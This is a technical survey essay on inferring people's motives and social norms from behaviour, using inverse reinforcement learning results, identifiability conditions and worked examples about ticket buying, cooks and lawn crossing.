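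Cushman (2013), in *Action, outcome, and value*, bases a theory of moral judgment on a division between two ways of learning. One attaches value to an action itself, because of how it has turned out before. The other predicts what the action will lead to and values the result. In its simplest form, the first kind of learning follows the rule

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

where r is the reward that has just followed action a, and α, between 0 and 1, is the speed of learning. The stored value Q(a) moves a little towards each new reward. It includes no information about why the rewards came.

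A rider who learned in this way on a line with 13.3 percent inspection would have a stored value of about −3 for buying a ticket and −8 for riding without one. If he moves to a line with 10 percent inspection and keeps acting on those values, he buys on 88 percent of trips (with β = 0.4), even though he has no attachment to the norm. We could identify the worried egoist in the first table with a questionnaire about inspection rates, but not this rider, because he may know the new rate.

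He would also respond differently from the norm-follower if the inspectors went away. The norm-follower would drop to buying a ticket 40 percent of the time on hearing the news and stay there. This rider would start at 88 percent, and his stored fear would fade only when he rode without a ticket and nothing happened. With α = 0.1, ten such trips would raise the value of riding without one from −8 to about −2.8, and he would then buy 48 percent of the time. Since he seldom rides without a ticket at first, this would take roughly forty trips in all. An observer who watched only the first week might mistake him for a norm-follower.

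A woman might learn to ride trains in a town where buying a ticket earns her approval worth 2 units, then move to a city where nobody notices what she does. Her stored values are still −1 for buying and −6 for not buying. If the observer counts her stored value as something she wants, her norm component is 2, because she values buying a ticket regardless of what it brings her. If the observer treats the value as a leftover from old rewards, it belongs to the planner and her norm component is 0. Both descriptions refer to the same mechanism, so further observation can't decide between them. The choice hardly matters for forecasting her behavior as long as the observer models how the value fades, but it matters a good deal when a program has to decide whether buying her a ticket would benefit her.

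It is uncertain how much compliance works this way. In several experiments people cooperated more when they had to decide quickly, which is what habitual cooperation would predict. Morris and Cushman note that these people might have become kinder rather than more compliant. But time pressure also made people quicker to retaliate, which fits a norm of reciprocity better than general kindness. Researchers in one study tried to separate the two explanations by giving some participants a norm of competition. These participants still cooperated more under time pressure, but the attempt to instill the norm had barely worked. They contributed only about one cent less, out of forty, than participants given a norm of cooperation. Morris and Cushman wanted experiments that varied both time pressure and the presence of the norm, but as of 2018 researchers had often not run them.

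Critics of Cushman's theory add that little evidence supports one of its main predictions, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will judge the same act differently. They also argue that moral judgment needs more than stored values. So habit probably does not explain all norm-following, but an observer who ignores it will misread people who follow norms out of habit.

### What an observer can assume instead

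Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that motives are unknowable. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will suffice.

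One of their suggestions is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only an unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the unlikely hand. Her call fits both explanations because, as in the ticket example, a different belief makes up for a different want. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether the decision used the cards or Bob's manner. They would have to assume that a variable labeled "probability of winning" really stands for that, and human brains have no such labels. One could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people who interpret each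 other in this way are already making a huge number of normative assumptions.

Other researchers have tried to learn the planner from data. In 2015, Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Their method assumes that the researchers have listed the important biases. Shah and colleagues (2019, cited in Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) tried to learn the planner with fewer restrictions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a submission from the same period that they considered a promising first try. It started with a flexible planner set to noisy rationality, then adjusted the planner to fit a systematically irrational demonstrator. This required either assuming that people are close to noisily rational or training on examples of planning.

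Either assumption could settle the ticket example, though perhaps wrongly. If a program assumes noisy rationality and correct beliefs, n = 2 fits the record perfectly, which leaves no reason to consider the worried egoist. A program that learns the planner from tasks with known rewards, such as gambling for small sums, would detect if the rider overestimated risks there. It would then have to assume that the rider makes the same mistake about ticket inspectors.

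#### How much a wrong planner matters

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it would be reassuring if a nearly correct planner always led to a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate set the problem up like this. The person's true planner is g and their true reward is R*. The observer assumes a different planner f, and so settles on a reward R′ for which

f(R′) = g(R*)

The observer's model is robust if R′ is always close enough to R*. In their first paper, "close enough" meant that the two rewards produced the same best policies or the same ranking of policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a distance from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies alike.

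The results are mostly discouraging. If the assumed planner is continuous, as noisily rational choice is, then no limit on the error in predicted behavior, however tight, guarantees a distance below 1. This is because some people may be nearly indifferent. With β = 0.4, a rider who prefers buying by 0.1 units buys 51 percent of the time, and one who prefers not buying by 0.1 units buys 49 percent of the time. A planner whose predictions are off by two percentage points can confuse these two riders, even though their preferences are opposite. Most riders are not that close to indifference, and for someone who buys on 88 percent of trips, an error this size would not change which option they seem to prefer. But a guarantee has to cover everyone, and an observer does not know in advance who is nearly indifferent.

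Skalse and Abate also show that the observer can't rely on a model with even slightly wrong probabilities for what follows each action. The largest error in the reward is at least 0.5 on their scale, however small the error in the probabilities. A rider with false beliefs about inspections acts as if those probabilities were different, so the result applies to the worried egoist. Suppose that getting away with a free ride gives a rider a thrill worth 20 units, and that being caught causes 180 units of shame in addition to the fine. At a 10 percent inspection rate these cancel:

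0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 180 = 0

If the rider believes the rate is 11 percent, they no longer do:

0.89 × 20 − 0.11 × 180 = −2

A mistake of one percentage point now has as much effect as the norm-follower's entire concern for the norm. If the feelings on both sides were stronger, a smaller mistake would have the same effect.

In the ticket example this can't happen, because the rider cares about an inspection only through the fine. A one-point error in the assumed belief changes the estimate of n by only 0.6 units. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards in a way like this, and warn that the true reward must remain among them. The restriction is therefore a normative assumption, which in this example is that riders feel neither thrill nor shame at an inspection.

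Their one positive result is that, for noisily rational choice, assuming the wrong β does not change the inferred ranking of policies, because it only scales the whole reward up or down. This helps less with separating motives, because the observer of the rider wants the norm component n alone, and the estimate of n depends on β. An observer who assumed β = 1 for the norm-follower would still rank buying first, but would estimate n as −1 instead of 2, as in the earlier table of riders who all buy on 88 percent of trips.

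#### Declaring how far people fall short

An observer can also assume only a limit on how badly the person chooses, without specifying a planner. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for groups of imperfect demonstrators who share one reward. Their method takes a declared number ε for each demonstrator and keeps every reward under which that demonstrator's behavior falls short of the best possible by at most ε. The feasible set consists of the rewards kept for every demonstrator.

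The rider's record shows what such a declaration does. At a 10 percent inspection rate, the advantage of buying is n + 3. If this is positive, the rider loses it on the 12 percent of trips without a ticket. If it is negative, the rider loses its absolute value on the other 88 percent. Suppose the observer declares that the rider's mistakes cost at most 0.6 units per trip. Then

0.12(n + 3) ≤ 0.6 and −0.88(n + 3) ≤ 0.6

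which puts n between about −3.7 and 2. The norm-follower is just inside the set and the worried egoist is well inside it. The would-be cheat, whose habit costs her 0.88 units per trip, is excluded. A declared limit of 0.9 would have let her back in, so her exclusion comes entirely from the declaration. A limit of zero would be worse still: a rider who makes no mistakes and sometimes buys and sometimes doesn't must be indifferent, so the only possible value would be n = −3.

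Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the feasible set. A new demonstrator shrinks it if they spend enough time on actions nobody had taken before and their declared limit is low enough. If the demonstrators are varied enough, the set can come close to the rewards that a perfect demonstrator would have revealed, even if none of them is nearly perfect. Two standard methods, one built on noisy rationality and one on ranking the demonstrators, can remain wrong by a fixed amount in cases where theirs succeeds. Kim and colleagues report that experiments in a grid world and in fine-tuning language models agreed with the theory.

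The guarantees hold only if the declared limits do not exclude the true reward. A supervisor may have a fair idea of how good a robot operator's or paid rater's work is. Limits are harder to set in the case of a norm, because judging how far a rider falls short of what they want requires knowing what they want. Even correct limits leave some useless rewards in the set, and Kim and colleagues add further constraints to deal with these. One such reward gives every action the same value, which amounts to the first degenerate explanation, where the rider wants nothing and buys tickets anyway.

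## Watching one person in several environments and with different partners

An observer can watch a person in a second environment instead of making more assumptions about them. If the person's wants stay the same, an explanation of their behavior has to fit both sets of observations, and many explanations that fit the first will not fit the second.

The rider with the travel card is an example. Let g be the guilt she would feel now about not paying, let h be what a clean record is worth to her at renewal, and let γ be her discount factor for the renewal. With β = 1, the log odds of buying are g + γh − 3. If γ is 1 and she buys on 73 percent of trips, then g + h = 4, and more trips will reveal nothing else. Now suppose the company postpones renewals, so that she gives them only half the weight:

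| Guilt now (g) | Value of a clean record later (h) | Buys when γ = 1 | Buys when γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 4 | 73% | 27% |

The three explanations predict the same behavior in the first setting but different behavior in the second, so watching her in both shows how much of her reward comes now rather than later.

### How a second environment fixes the reward

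In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general result of this kind for noisily rational demonstrators with a known β. They start from the freedom that potential shaping leaves in one environment. For any choice of v, the value of being in each state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy:

R(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

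The first term comes from the behavior, and v is free. A second environment with the same reward gives a second formula for R, with its own policy π̃, discount factor γ̃, average Ẽ and value function ṽ. Setting the two formulas equal gives

v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] − ṽ(s) + γ̃ Ẽ[ṽ(s′)] = (1/β) log(π̃(a|s) / π(a|s))

The observer knows the right-hand side. The left-hand side has 2|S| unknowns, and there are |S||A| equations, one for each state-action pair. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if the left-hand side can be zero for every state and action only when v or ṽ is constant. If the environments are value-distinguishing, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant, which does not affect the person's choices.

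Villin and Dimitrakakis use an equivalent test, which they adapt from Rolland and colleagues (2022). Let T_a be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a in the first environment, and T̃_a the matrix for the second. Put the matrices I − γT_a and I − γ̃T̃_a side by side, and stack these pairs for all the actions. The environments are different enough if

rank [I − γT_a, I − γ̃T̃_a] = 2|S| − 1

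The rank can't reach 2|S|, because a suitable pair of constant functions always makes the left-hand side of the earlier equation zero.

Changing the discount rate or the dynamics can separate norm-following from self-interest, but may not. If nothing the rider does affects what happens next, the left-hand side is the same for every action, and changing the discount rate adds no information. Postponing the renewal was informative because buying a ticket changed her record. A smaller change also makes the estimate of h more sensitive to measurement error. If her weight on the renewal fell from 1 to 0.95 instead of to 0.5, an error in the measured difference between the two log odds would be multiplied by 20 in the estimate, rather than by 2.

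A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. A rider who is leaving the country has less and less use for a clean record as her last day approaches, but there is no reason to expect her conscience to change. Cao and colleagues show that behavior before a deadline can determine the reward up to a constant if the person wants the same things at every step and the observer knows what the final state is worth to them. The person must also be able to reach every state, and their actions must lead to sufficiently varied futures. In practice, the observer needs many runs up to the deadline, because each run passes through each stage only once.

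All this assumes that the person wants the same things in both environments, which the observer can partly check. Two policies contain 2|S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, which is always more than the |S||A| − 1 in a common reward once the constant is set aside. Most pairs of policies therefore have no common reward. If the observer finds none, either the person's wants changed or the assumed planner is wrong. Finding one is less conclusive because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, and an unknown planner can include a different mistake for every environment.

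Even when the method works, the observer recovers only the total reward, not its two parts, however many environments they watch. In the table above, g looks like the norm and h looks like self-interest only because the accompanying story describes them that way. A clean record might be worth 4 units because it brings a discount or because the rider is proud of it. Either reward would arrive on the day she renews, so the observer couldn't use timing to tell them apart.

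The second environment is still useful to an observer who knows the selfish component from another source, such as a complete price list. Subtracting that component from the total leaves the norm component up to a constant, which determines how much the rider prefers complying to not complying, apart from the money. With only one environment, the result would still contain the free function v.

### Choosing which environments to watch

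Some environments are more informative than others, and two papers from 2026 study how to choose among them. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, describe the reward as a weighted sum of features and prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to rule out wrong weights that a second environment would rule out. This happens because, much as with the rank condition on features, feedback in an environment cannot reveal a change in the weights that is perpendicular to every difference in features between the courses of action possible there. A second environment can reveal the change if it offers courses of action whose features differ in that direction.

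Observing the same person on another line, where the material stakes and the norm's demand did not rise together, would supply the variation missing from the short and long trips discussed earlier. The observer could then separate the two motives as well as determine their combined effect, but only because they have already decided which feature is money and which is the norm.

Larian and colleagues choose environments greedily. At each step they add the one that contributes the most constraints not yet covered, and then they pick feedback within the chosen environments in the same way. They tested this on two families of 50 simulated environments, one of plain grids and one of grids with lava to avoid. All the environments in a family shared a reward, and ten in each family were used only for testing. The rewards learned from the chosen feedback led to no loss in the unseen plain grids and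 almost none in the unseen lava grids. Feedback sampled evenly across the environments, with the same budget, did worse even though it drew on slightly more environments on average (for demonstrations in the plain grids, 5.2 compared with 4.3 for the greedy method).

But the teacher choosing here already knows the true reward and wants to convey it, whereas an observer trying to discover someone's motives has to choose without that knowledge. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) addresses the observer's problem. The observer first watches the demonstrator in each available environment in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how strongly the demonstrator's behavior in each environment would respond to small changes in the weights, and picks the environment that is most informative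 about the weights that are most uncertain.

They prove that after the first phase, the loss from acting on the learned reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of available environments. The guarantee extends to new environments unless behavior there depends on a part of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. In that case, some error may remain however many more demonstrations are observed.

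In one test, the demonstrator was a program that moved through mazes with three rewarding goals, and the method had 100 mazes to choose from. A version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a method that took the mazes in turn did after 100. This version often picked mazes with no path to any goal. The demonstrator wandered at random in those mazes, which showed that it had no preference among the places it could reach. Similarly, watching people when they can't get what they seem to want may show whether they want anything else.

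The theoretical guarantee covers the version with the first phase, but in tests that version took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version that skipped it. Villin and colleagues suggest that their conditions are too cautious. When all the environments gave the same information about the reward, choosing among them brought no benefit.

### Why a new partner is like a new environment

Researchers can easily rearrange a simulated maze, but they can't rebuild a railway to study one passenger. However, people regularly work and travel with different partners, which can have a similar effect to changing the environment because the same action can lead to different results. For example, a cook who leaves a tomato on the counter can expect a diligent colleague to make soup with it and a less diligent one to leave it there.

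Villin and Dimitrakakis use this to separate what a person wants for themselves from how much they care about others. In their model, person i has an own reward r_i and an altruism level λ_i. In a group of n people, person i acts on the effective reward

R_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a_i) + (λ_i / (n − 1)) Σ r_k(s,a_k)

where a_i is person i's own action, a lists everyone's actions, and the sum runs over the other members of the group. A selfish person has λ = 0. Someone with λ = 1 cares as much about the others' average reward as about their own, and someone with λ = −1 would give up a unit to reduce that average by a unit. If everyone has λ = −1, the effective rewards add up to zero and one person's gain is the others' loss. If everyone has λ = n − 1, they all have the same effective reward and form a perfect team.

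The members of a group affect each other, so the model needs a version of noisily rational choice for several people. It uses the quantal response equilibrium, in which each person chooses in the noisily rational way given how the others behave. Rearranging the choice formula gives

(1/β) log π_i(a|s) = r_i(s,a) + (λ_i / (n − 1)) Σ r̄_k(s) + γ E[V_i(s′)] − V_i(s)

r̄_k(s) is the reward that partner k can expect in state s, given how k behaves there. E now averages over the partners' actions as well as chance. A new partner therefore changes the transition probabilities for person i, even though the rules of the game are the same.

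The altruism term does not contain person i's action, because everyone moves at once and a partner's reward depends only on the state and the partner's own move. In a single round, the term would be the same whatever i did, so it would not affect i's choice. In this model, people can show altruism only by moving the group into states that are good for their partners, such as one with a tomato within reach. They can show malice by standing in front of the cooking pot to block their partners.

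### What the theorem requires

The main theorem concerns n + 1 people who play in groups of n, with each person observed in at least two groups. If every such pair of groups passes the rank test above, the observer can recover everyone's λ exactly and everyone's own reward up to a constant. Three groups can be enough. For example, if three cooks work in pairs, the observer sees each cook twice by watching all three pairings.

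To see why, suppose the observer's estimate of one cook's λ is too high by δ. The equation could still fit her behavior only if another term offset δ times her partner's expected reward. Her value function V can't do this, because the rank test allows it to change only by a constant, and her partner's expected reward varies from state to state. Changing the estimate of her own reward could offset the error with one partner, but the same change would be wrong with the other.

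Finally, the observer may have misjudged the cook's partners. If their rewards were half as large as the observer thought, a cook who cared about them twice as much would behave the same way. But the observer also watches the partners and can infer from their choices how much they have at stake. Two suitable groups are enough to determine a selfish cook's reward, but if the cook isn't selfish, the observer must also work out what the partners want. Once the observer has done that, not knowing λ in advance creates no further ambiguity.

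The argument assumes that the partners' rewards vary between states. If their rewards were the same in every state, the cook could neither help nor harm them, and λ would not affect what she did.

It also relies on everyone having the same β, which the theorem takes as known. This lets the observer compare one person's rewards with another's. Suppose a partner is half as consistent as the observer assumes. His choices respond half as strongly to what he wants, so the observer estimates his rewards at half their true size. The cook's concern for him then looks twice as large as it is.

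The model also assumes that members of a group know each other's own rewards, which Villin and Dimitrakakis consider reasonable for people who are familiar with each other. Otherwise, people's behavior would change as they got to know one another. Another assumption is that each person has the same λ towards everyone. This helps with the theorem because a new partner adds no new unknown to the cook's altruism, but many people are kinder to their friends. The model would use the same λ for a colleague the cook likes and one the cook resents.

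Equilibrium play is also a strong assumption. These equilibria are not unique for given rewards in general, although Villin and Dimitrakakis state that they are. For example, two people who are rewarded only for making the same choice may settle on either option if they are consistent enough. The theorem still holds because it works backwards from behavior that the observer has already seen. Forecasting how a new group would behave might also require predicting which equilibrium its members would reach.

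### What the simulations found

Real observers have limited data and can't easily verify the rank test, so Villin and Dimitrakakis estimate the rewards and altruism levels with Bayesian methods. Their preferred method first infers which policies could have produced the data. It then gives more weight to rewards that make those policies close to each person's noisily rational response to the others. A more direct method calculates the equilibrium for each candidate reward and measures how well it predicts the data.

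The first experiment used randomly generated games with 512 states, five actions and three players drawn from a pool of four. Each method had 200 recorded games of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among the four possible groups. Errors are scaled so that random guessing has an error of 1.

| Method | Altruism error, several groups | Altruism error, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred method | 0.024 | 0.352 |
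| Direct method | 0.040 | 0.059 |

For the preferred method, watching several groups reduced the altruism error by a factor of nearly 15 without any additional data. The error in people's own rewards fell by a factor of about seven. But the direct method did nearly as well with one group as with four, which is surprising if many rewards fit one group's behavior equally well. Something other than the behavior must have determined which rewards the method inferred, presumably the prior and the limits on reward size.

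Further tests support this explanation. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior on rewards nearly flat, both methods' estimates of people's own rewards became no better than guesses. A very tight prior also caused problems. The theorem assumes unlimited data, and with the limited data in these experiments, the result still depended on a sensible prior. The direct method was less reliable in four-player games, where it performed worse as it received more data.

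Both methods also worked less well when players were very random or almost perfectly consistent. In the main random games, β was 0.1, so a player who preferred one of two actions by one unit would choose it only about 52 percent of the time. Players this random try every action, which helps an observer.

The second experiment, based on the video game Overcooked, had three simulated chefs who worked in pairs. One was rewarded for delivering soup, one for cooking it, and one for both. All were selfish or slightly spiteful, with λ between −0.25 and 0. After inferring the chefs' rewards, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with a program that acted on the inferred rewards, and set the program's altruism anywhere from −8 to 8. They then compared how well the partner did with this program and with one given the true rewards.

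With data from all three pairings, the preferred method came close to this ideal across the whole range, even though the data included no kind chef. Its error in the partner's results was 0.025, compared with 0.330 when it had the same amount of data from only one pairing. MAMQL, an existing method that also used data from one pairing, had an error of 0.450. With MAMQL, the partner did no better, and in some cases did worse, as the researchers increased the program's intended altruism.

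A wrong estimate of the partner's reward can explain this failure. A program with λ = 8 gives that estimate eight times the weight of its own reward, so any mistake in it strongly affects what the program does. The scores are consistent with this explanation. MAMQL's altruism error was only 0.080, but its error in the chefs' own rewards was 0.330, against 0.016 for the preferred method with several pairings. The low altruism errors are not very impressive, because the methods allowed levels from −5 to 5 while the chefs' true levels were all within 0.25 of zero, so even assuming that everyone was selfish would have been nearly right.

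The demonstrators in both experiments were simulated and played the equilibrium that the theory assumes, so the results show that the methods can work when the model is true. Neither experiment included people, who might misjudge a colleague or hold a grudge, and Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether their measures of imperfect play capture human irrationality.

### From altruism to norms

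Altruism is not the same as following a norm, and Villin and Dimitrakakis did not test norms, so the rest of this argument is reasoning from their model. Suppose a cook's own reward is the sum of a selfish component and a norm component, and both depend only on the state and her own action. Changing her partner changes the altruism term and what is likely to happen next, but not this sum. By the theorem, the observer would recover her altruism and her own reward, but could not separate the norm component from the selfish one. Likewise, changing who sat next to a rider would not separate her respect for the fare from the 3 units it costs.

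A change of partners can reveal a norm that applies in one group but not in another. For example, a cook might work in some kitchens where cooks have to wash their own pans and in others without that rule. The observer could apply the theorem separately to the groups in each kind of kitchen. Each application would give the cook's own reward up to a constant, and the difference between the two rewards would show how much more she wanted to wash her pans where the rule applied.

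For this difference to be the norm component, the rule must be the only thing affecting her own reward that changed. Here are three cooks with β = 1 who each lose 1 unit of effort by washing a pan:

| Cook | Washes where the rule applies | Washes where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Values following the rule at 2 | 73% | 27% |
| Enjoys a clean pan by 2 | 73% | 73% |
| Avoids a scolding that would cost 2 | 73% | 27% |

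Comparing kitchens identifies the cook who likes clean pans. It doesn't separate the cook who respects the rule from the one who fears her colleagues, because the scolding is present only where the rule is. Separating them requires assuming that a change of kitchen affects one motive and not the other, which economists call an exclusion restriction. That assumption is doubtful here because the colleagues whose expectations support a social norm, on Bicchieri's account, are often the same ones who would object to a dirty pan.

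Pooling the data from all the kitchens would be worse. If the rule existed mainly where colleagues cared about clean pans, a cook who followed it would wash more when she worked with them. A model that allowed her only one reward of her own could then explain the extra washing as altruism, even if she didn't care about her colleagues.

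## Comparing people who share a norm but want different things

An observer can also watch many people in the same place. The people in a park or an office want different things, but the same norms apply to all of them. If they behave alike anyway, something they have in common is a better explanation than a separate private reason for each person. Treating norms as shared and desires as personal lets the observer combine evidence about the norm from everyone they watch.

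### Ten people and a lawn

A path runs around a lawn, and there is no sign telling people what to do. Ten people come past on different errands, and all ten keep to the path, although several could have saved time by cutting across. Suppose each of them would avoid the lawn with probability 0.4 if there were no norm against walking on it, and with probability 0.9 if there were. The first person favors the norm by a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. If people decide independently, the ratios multiply:

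(0.9 / 0.4)^10 = 2.25^10 ≈ 3,300

An observer who initially gave the norm a 1 percent chance would now give it 97 percent. One person may just like the path, but without a norm, the chance that all ten would avoid the lawn is about 1 in 10,000. Someone who crosses is evidence against the norm, with a ratio of 0.1/0.6, or 1/6. If one of the ten had crossed, the combined ratio would have been about 250.

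The figure of 0.4 is the observer's estimate of what people's errands alone would lead them to do. An observer who thought that nearly everyone preferred paths would learn little from seeing ten people on one. Some walkers are also much more informative than others:

| Walker | Avoids without a norm | Avoids with a norm | Likelihood ratio | Share of avoiders who do so because of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
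| Out for a stroll | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 5% |
| Average errand | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 56% |
| Late for a train | 0.10 | 0.70 | 7 | 86% |

The last column is about motive, which is a separate question from whether the norm exists. If there is a norm, 70 out of 100 late walkers keep off the lawn. Assuming the norm never leads anyone to cross, 10 of them would have kept off anyway, and the other 60 do so because of it. The observer can estimate this share but can't tell which walkers are in it.

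Now suppose the lawn might be muddy instead, and that people would also avoid a muddy lawn with probability 0.9. The walkers have different errands, but they all dislike mud, so their behavior fits both explanations equally well. If each explanation began with a 1 percent chance, each has a 49 percent chance after ten people, and watching a thousand more would not favor either.

To rule out mud as the reason people keep off a lawn, the observer needs to compare people who differ in how much they mind it. Someone in rubber boots whose only concern was mud might avoid a muddy lawn with probability 0.4. If ten people in boots all kept to the path, their behavior would favor the norm over mud by 3,300 to one. The observer can't make the same comparison for the wish to avoid being shouted at by a gardener, because nobody is protected from that as boots protect people from mud. Like the scolding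 in the kitchens, such shouting happens only where there is a norm.

The calculation also depends on people deciding independently. If nine of the walkers just followed the first, the ratio would still be 2.25. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in groups of AI agents playing games in which they can contribute to a common pool. When everyone comes to contribute a lot, the cause may be shared expectations, but it may also be imitation or the hope of favorable treatment in return.

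### How people infer norms from others

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that ordinary people reason about norms roughly as follows. A visitor to a foreign cafeteria who sees someone carry a tray across the room can't tell whether that person likes returning trays or has to. If a second person leaves a tray on the table, a norm seems less likely, but if a third person scolds the second, a norm seems more likely again.

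Their model has an actor, who may comply with the norm, and a judge, who may object if the actor doesn't. Let N be whether the norm exists, D whether the actor wants to comply, and A what the actor does. After seeing A, the observer updates by Bayes' rule:

P(N|A) ∝ P(N) Σ P(D|N) P(A|D,N)

The sum runs over the actor's possible desires. A similar formula covers the judge, who has a separate desire but is subject to the same N. In this fully connected version, a norm can change what people want, and it can also change how they act regardless of what they want. Tan and Ong compare it with two simpler versions. In one, desires are independent of the norm, so P(D|N) becomes P(D), which roughly matches Kant's division between desire and duty. In the other, the norm affects actions only through desires, so P(A|D,N) becomes P(A|D), in line with Hume's view that only desires move people to act.

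The study tested the models on 200 Americans recruited online. In one story, Bailey leaves a tray on the table and Casey, who was watching, either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the other, Avery drops some paper in the street. Some participants estimated the probabilities that go into the models, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if the norm existed. Others judged how likely the norm and the desires were, given what the characters did. The table gives the correlation between these judgments and each model's predictions.

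| Model | Trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Desires independent of the norm | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norm works only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Participants lowered their estimate of the norm after a violation and raised it again when someone objected. They also thought a norm would make people want to comply, and would make compliance more likely even among people with the same desire. Both answers favor the fully connected model. But in the tray story, both simpler versions predicted participants' conclusions better than that model, and a model without any norm did equally well. Tan and Ong suggest that participants differed too much for the average to show which model they were using. The study is decent evidence that people consider both norms and desires, but weaker evidence about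 how they combine them.

Many participants were also sure, before they saw anyone act, that the norm existed. Each story had one actor and one judge, so the experiment did not test whether people draw stronger conclusions from ten walkers than from one. The model also does not separate respect for the norm from fear of a scolding, because its direct link from norm to action covers both.

### Newcomers who learn the rules

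In the lawn example, the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9 were simply given. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a program that calculates such probabilities by working out what others would do with and without a norm. Person i has their own reward R_i and loses C_i(ν) by violating a norm ν. If the set of norms N is known, person i acts on

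R_i′ = R_i − Σ C_i(ν) ν(h)

where the sum runs over the norms in N, and ν(h) is 1 if the person's history of states and actions, h, violates ν and 0 if it does not. When people are unsure which norms exist, the cost is averaged over the possibilities. The second term plays the part of the norm component, and because it depends on the history, it can include duties to repay or to finish something in time.

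The program observes what others do and updates its belief in each norm separately, assuming their choices are noisily rational. With β = 1, a cost of 2.6 units for crossing the lawn would raise the probability of avoiding it from 0.4 to 0.9. The program infers which norms exist, but it assumes how much the others care about them. It also assumes that the others already know the norms with certainty and plan to comply. In a population that mixes norm-followers with selfish people, it would treat the selfish people's behavior as evidence that there was no norm.

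Oldenburg and Tan tested the program in a simulated world where agents pick apples that grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including a duty for cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30 percent dirty. The newcomer had a list of 68 possible norms and learned most of the five within 300 steps. Earlier programs that learned by trial and error, without a model of the others' reasons, needed millions of steps.

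However, the newcomer also learned many other norms. By the end it had found 83 percent of the real norms on average, but only 32 percent of the norms it was confident about were real. For instance, it concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55 percent dirty, because it never saw them do so. In fact, the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. It also gave too low a probability to a real norm, the farmers' duty to pay their cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so after 300 steps the newcomer gave this duty a probability of only about 0.4.

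In another test, all three agents were newcomers and there were no existing norms to learn. Each agent assumed that the others shared some norm and tried out the norms it thought likely, which gave the others evidence for those norms. Over time they came to share a set of norms, many of which served no purpose. An observer who arrived afterwards would be right to infer shared norms, even though the norms began with agents misreading each other's behavior.

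*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether large language models can do the newcomer's job without a list of candidate norms. The model controls a character in a simulated café, shop or similar place, alongside five to nine others with their own goals. Everyone is subject to the same hidden norm, one of 50, such as a rule about which door to leave by. A red cross appears over anyone who breaks it. After 200 steps of watching and acting, the model has to finish new tasks without breaking the norm.

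The best model finished the whole task without a violation in 55.3 percent of test episodes. The models sometimes learned from being sanctioned themselves, but made poor use of other characters' behavior and the sanctions those characters received. Fine-tuning improved this very little. So even recent models seem bad at the comparison the lawn example relies on.

Li and colleagues made their norms arbitrary so that models could not rely on rules they already knew. This also rules out most shared practical reasons, such as mud, for using the same door. Real norms often benefit the people who follow them, which makes them harder to distinguish from shared self-interest. The benchmark still does not separate norm-following from self-interest, because the newcomer's reward includes a penalty for each sanction.

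### One person with different tasks

Varying what one person is trying to do can replace varying the people. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a person's total reward in a task is

Y = θ + R

where R is the reward for the task, which the observer knows, and θ is what the person brings to every task. For a driver, R might reward parking in a given space, while θ includes courtesy to other drivers.

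If the observer can choose the tasks, θ is easy to find. In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state where the reward is zero. If the observer sets the task reward for staying to R and the person stays, θ + R is at least zero, so θ is at least −R. If the person leaves, θ is at most −R. The observer then chooses the next R so that −R is halfway through the remaining range for θ. When θ lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine it to within 0.01 for all states at once. The method relies on the person always choosing the better option, because one mistake would permanently exclude the true value from the search.

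More often, the tasks simply come up. Amin and colleagues consider a program that proposes how to do each task and is corrected only if its proposal falls short by more than ε. It keeps a region of possible values for θ and acts on the one at the center. Each correction rules out about half of the region, and the program draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. When θ has d parts, the program makes at most

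2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

mistakes, however the tasks are chosen. For ten parts and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 1,065. No program can avoid a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d in the worst case.

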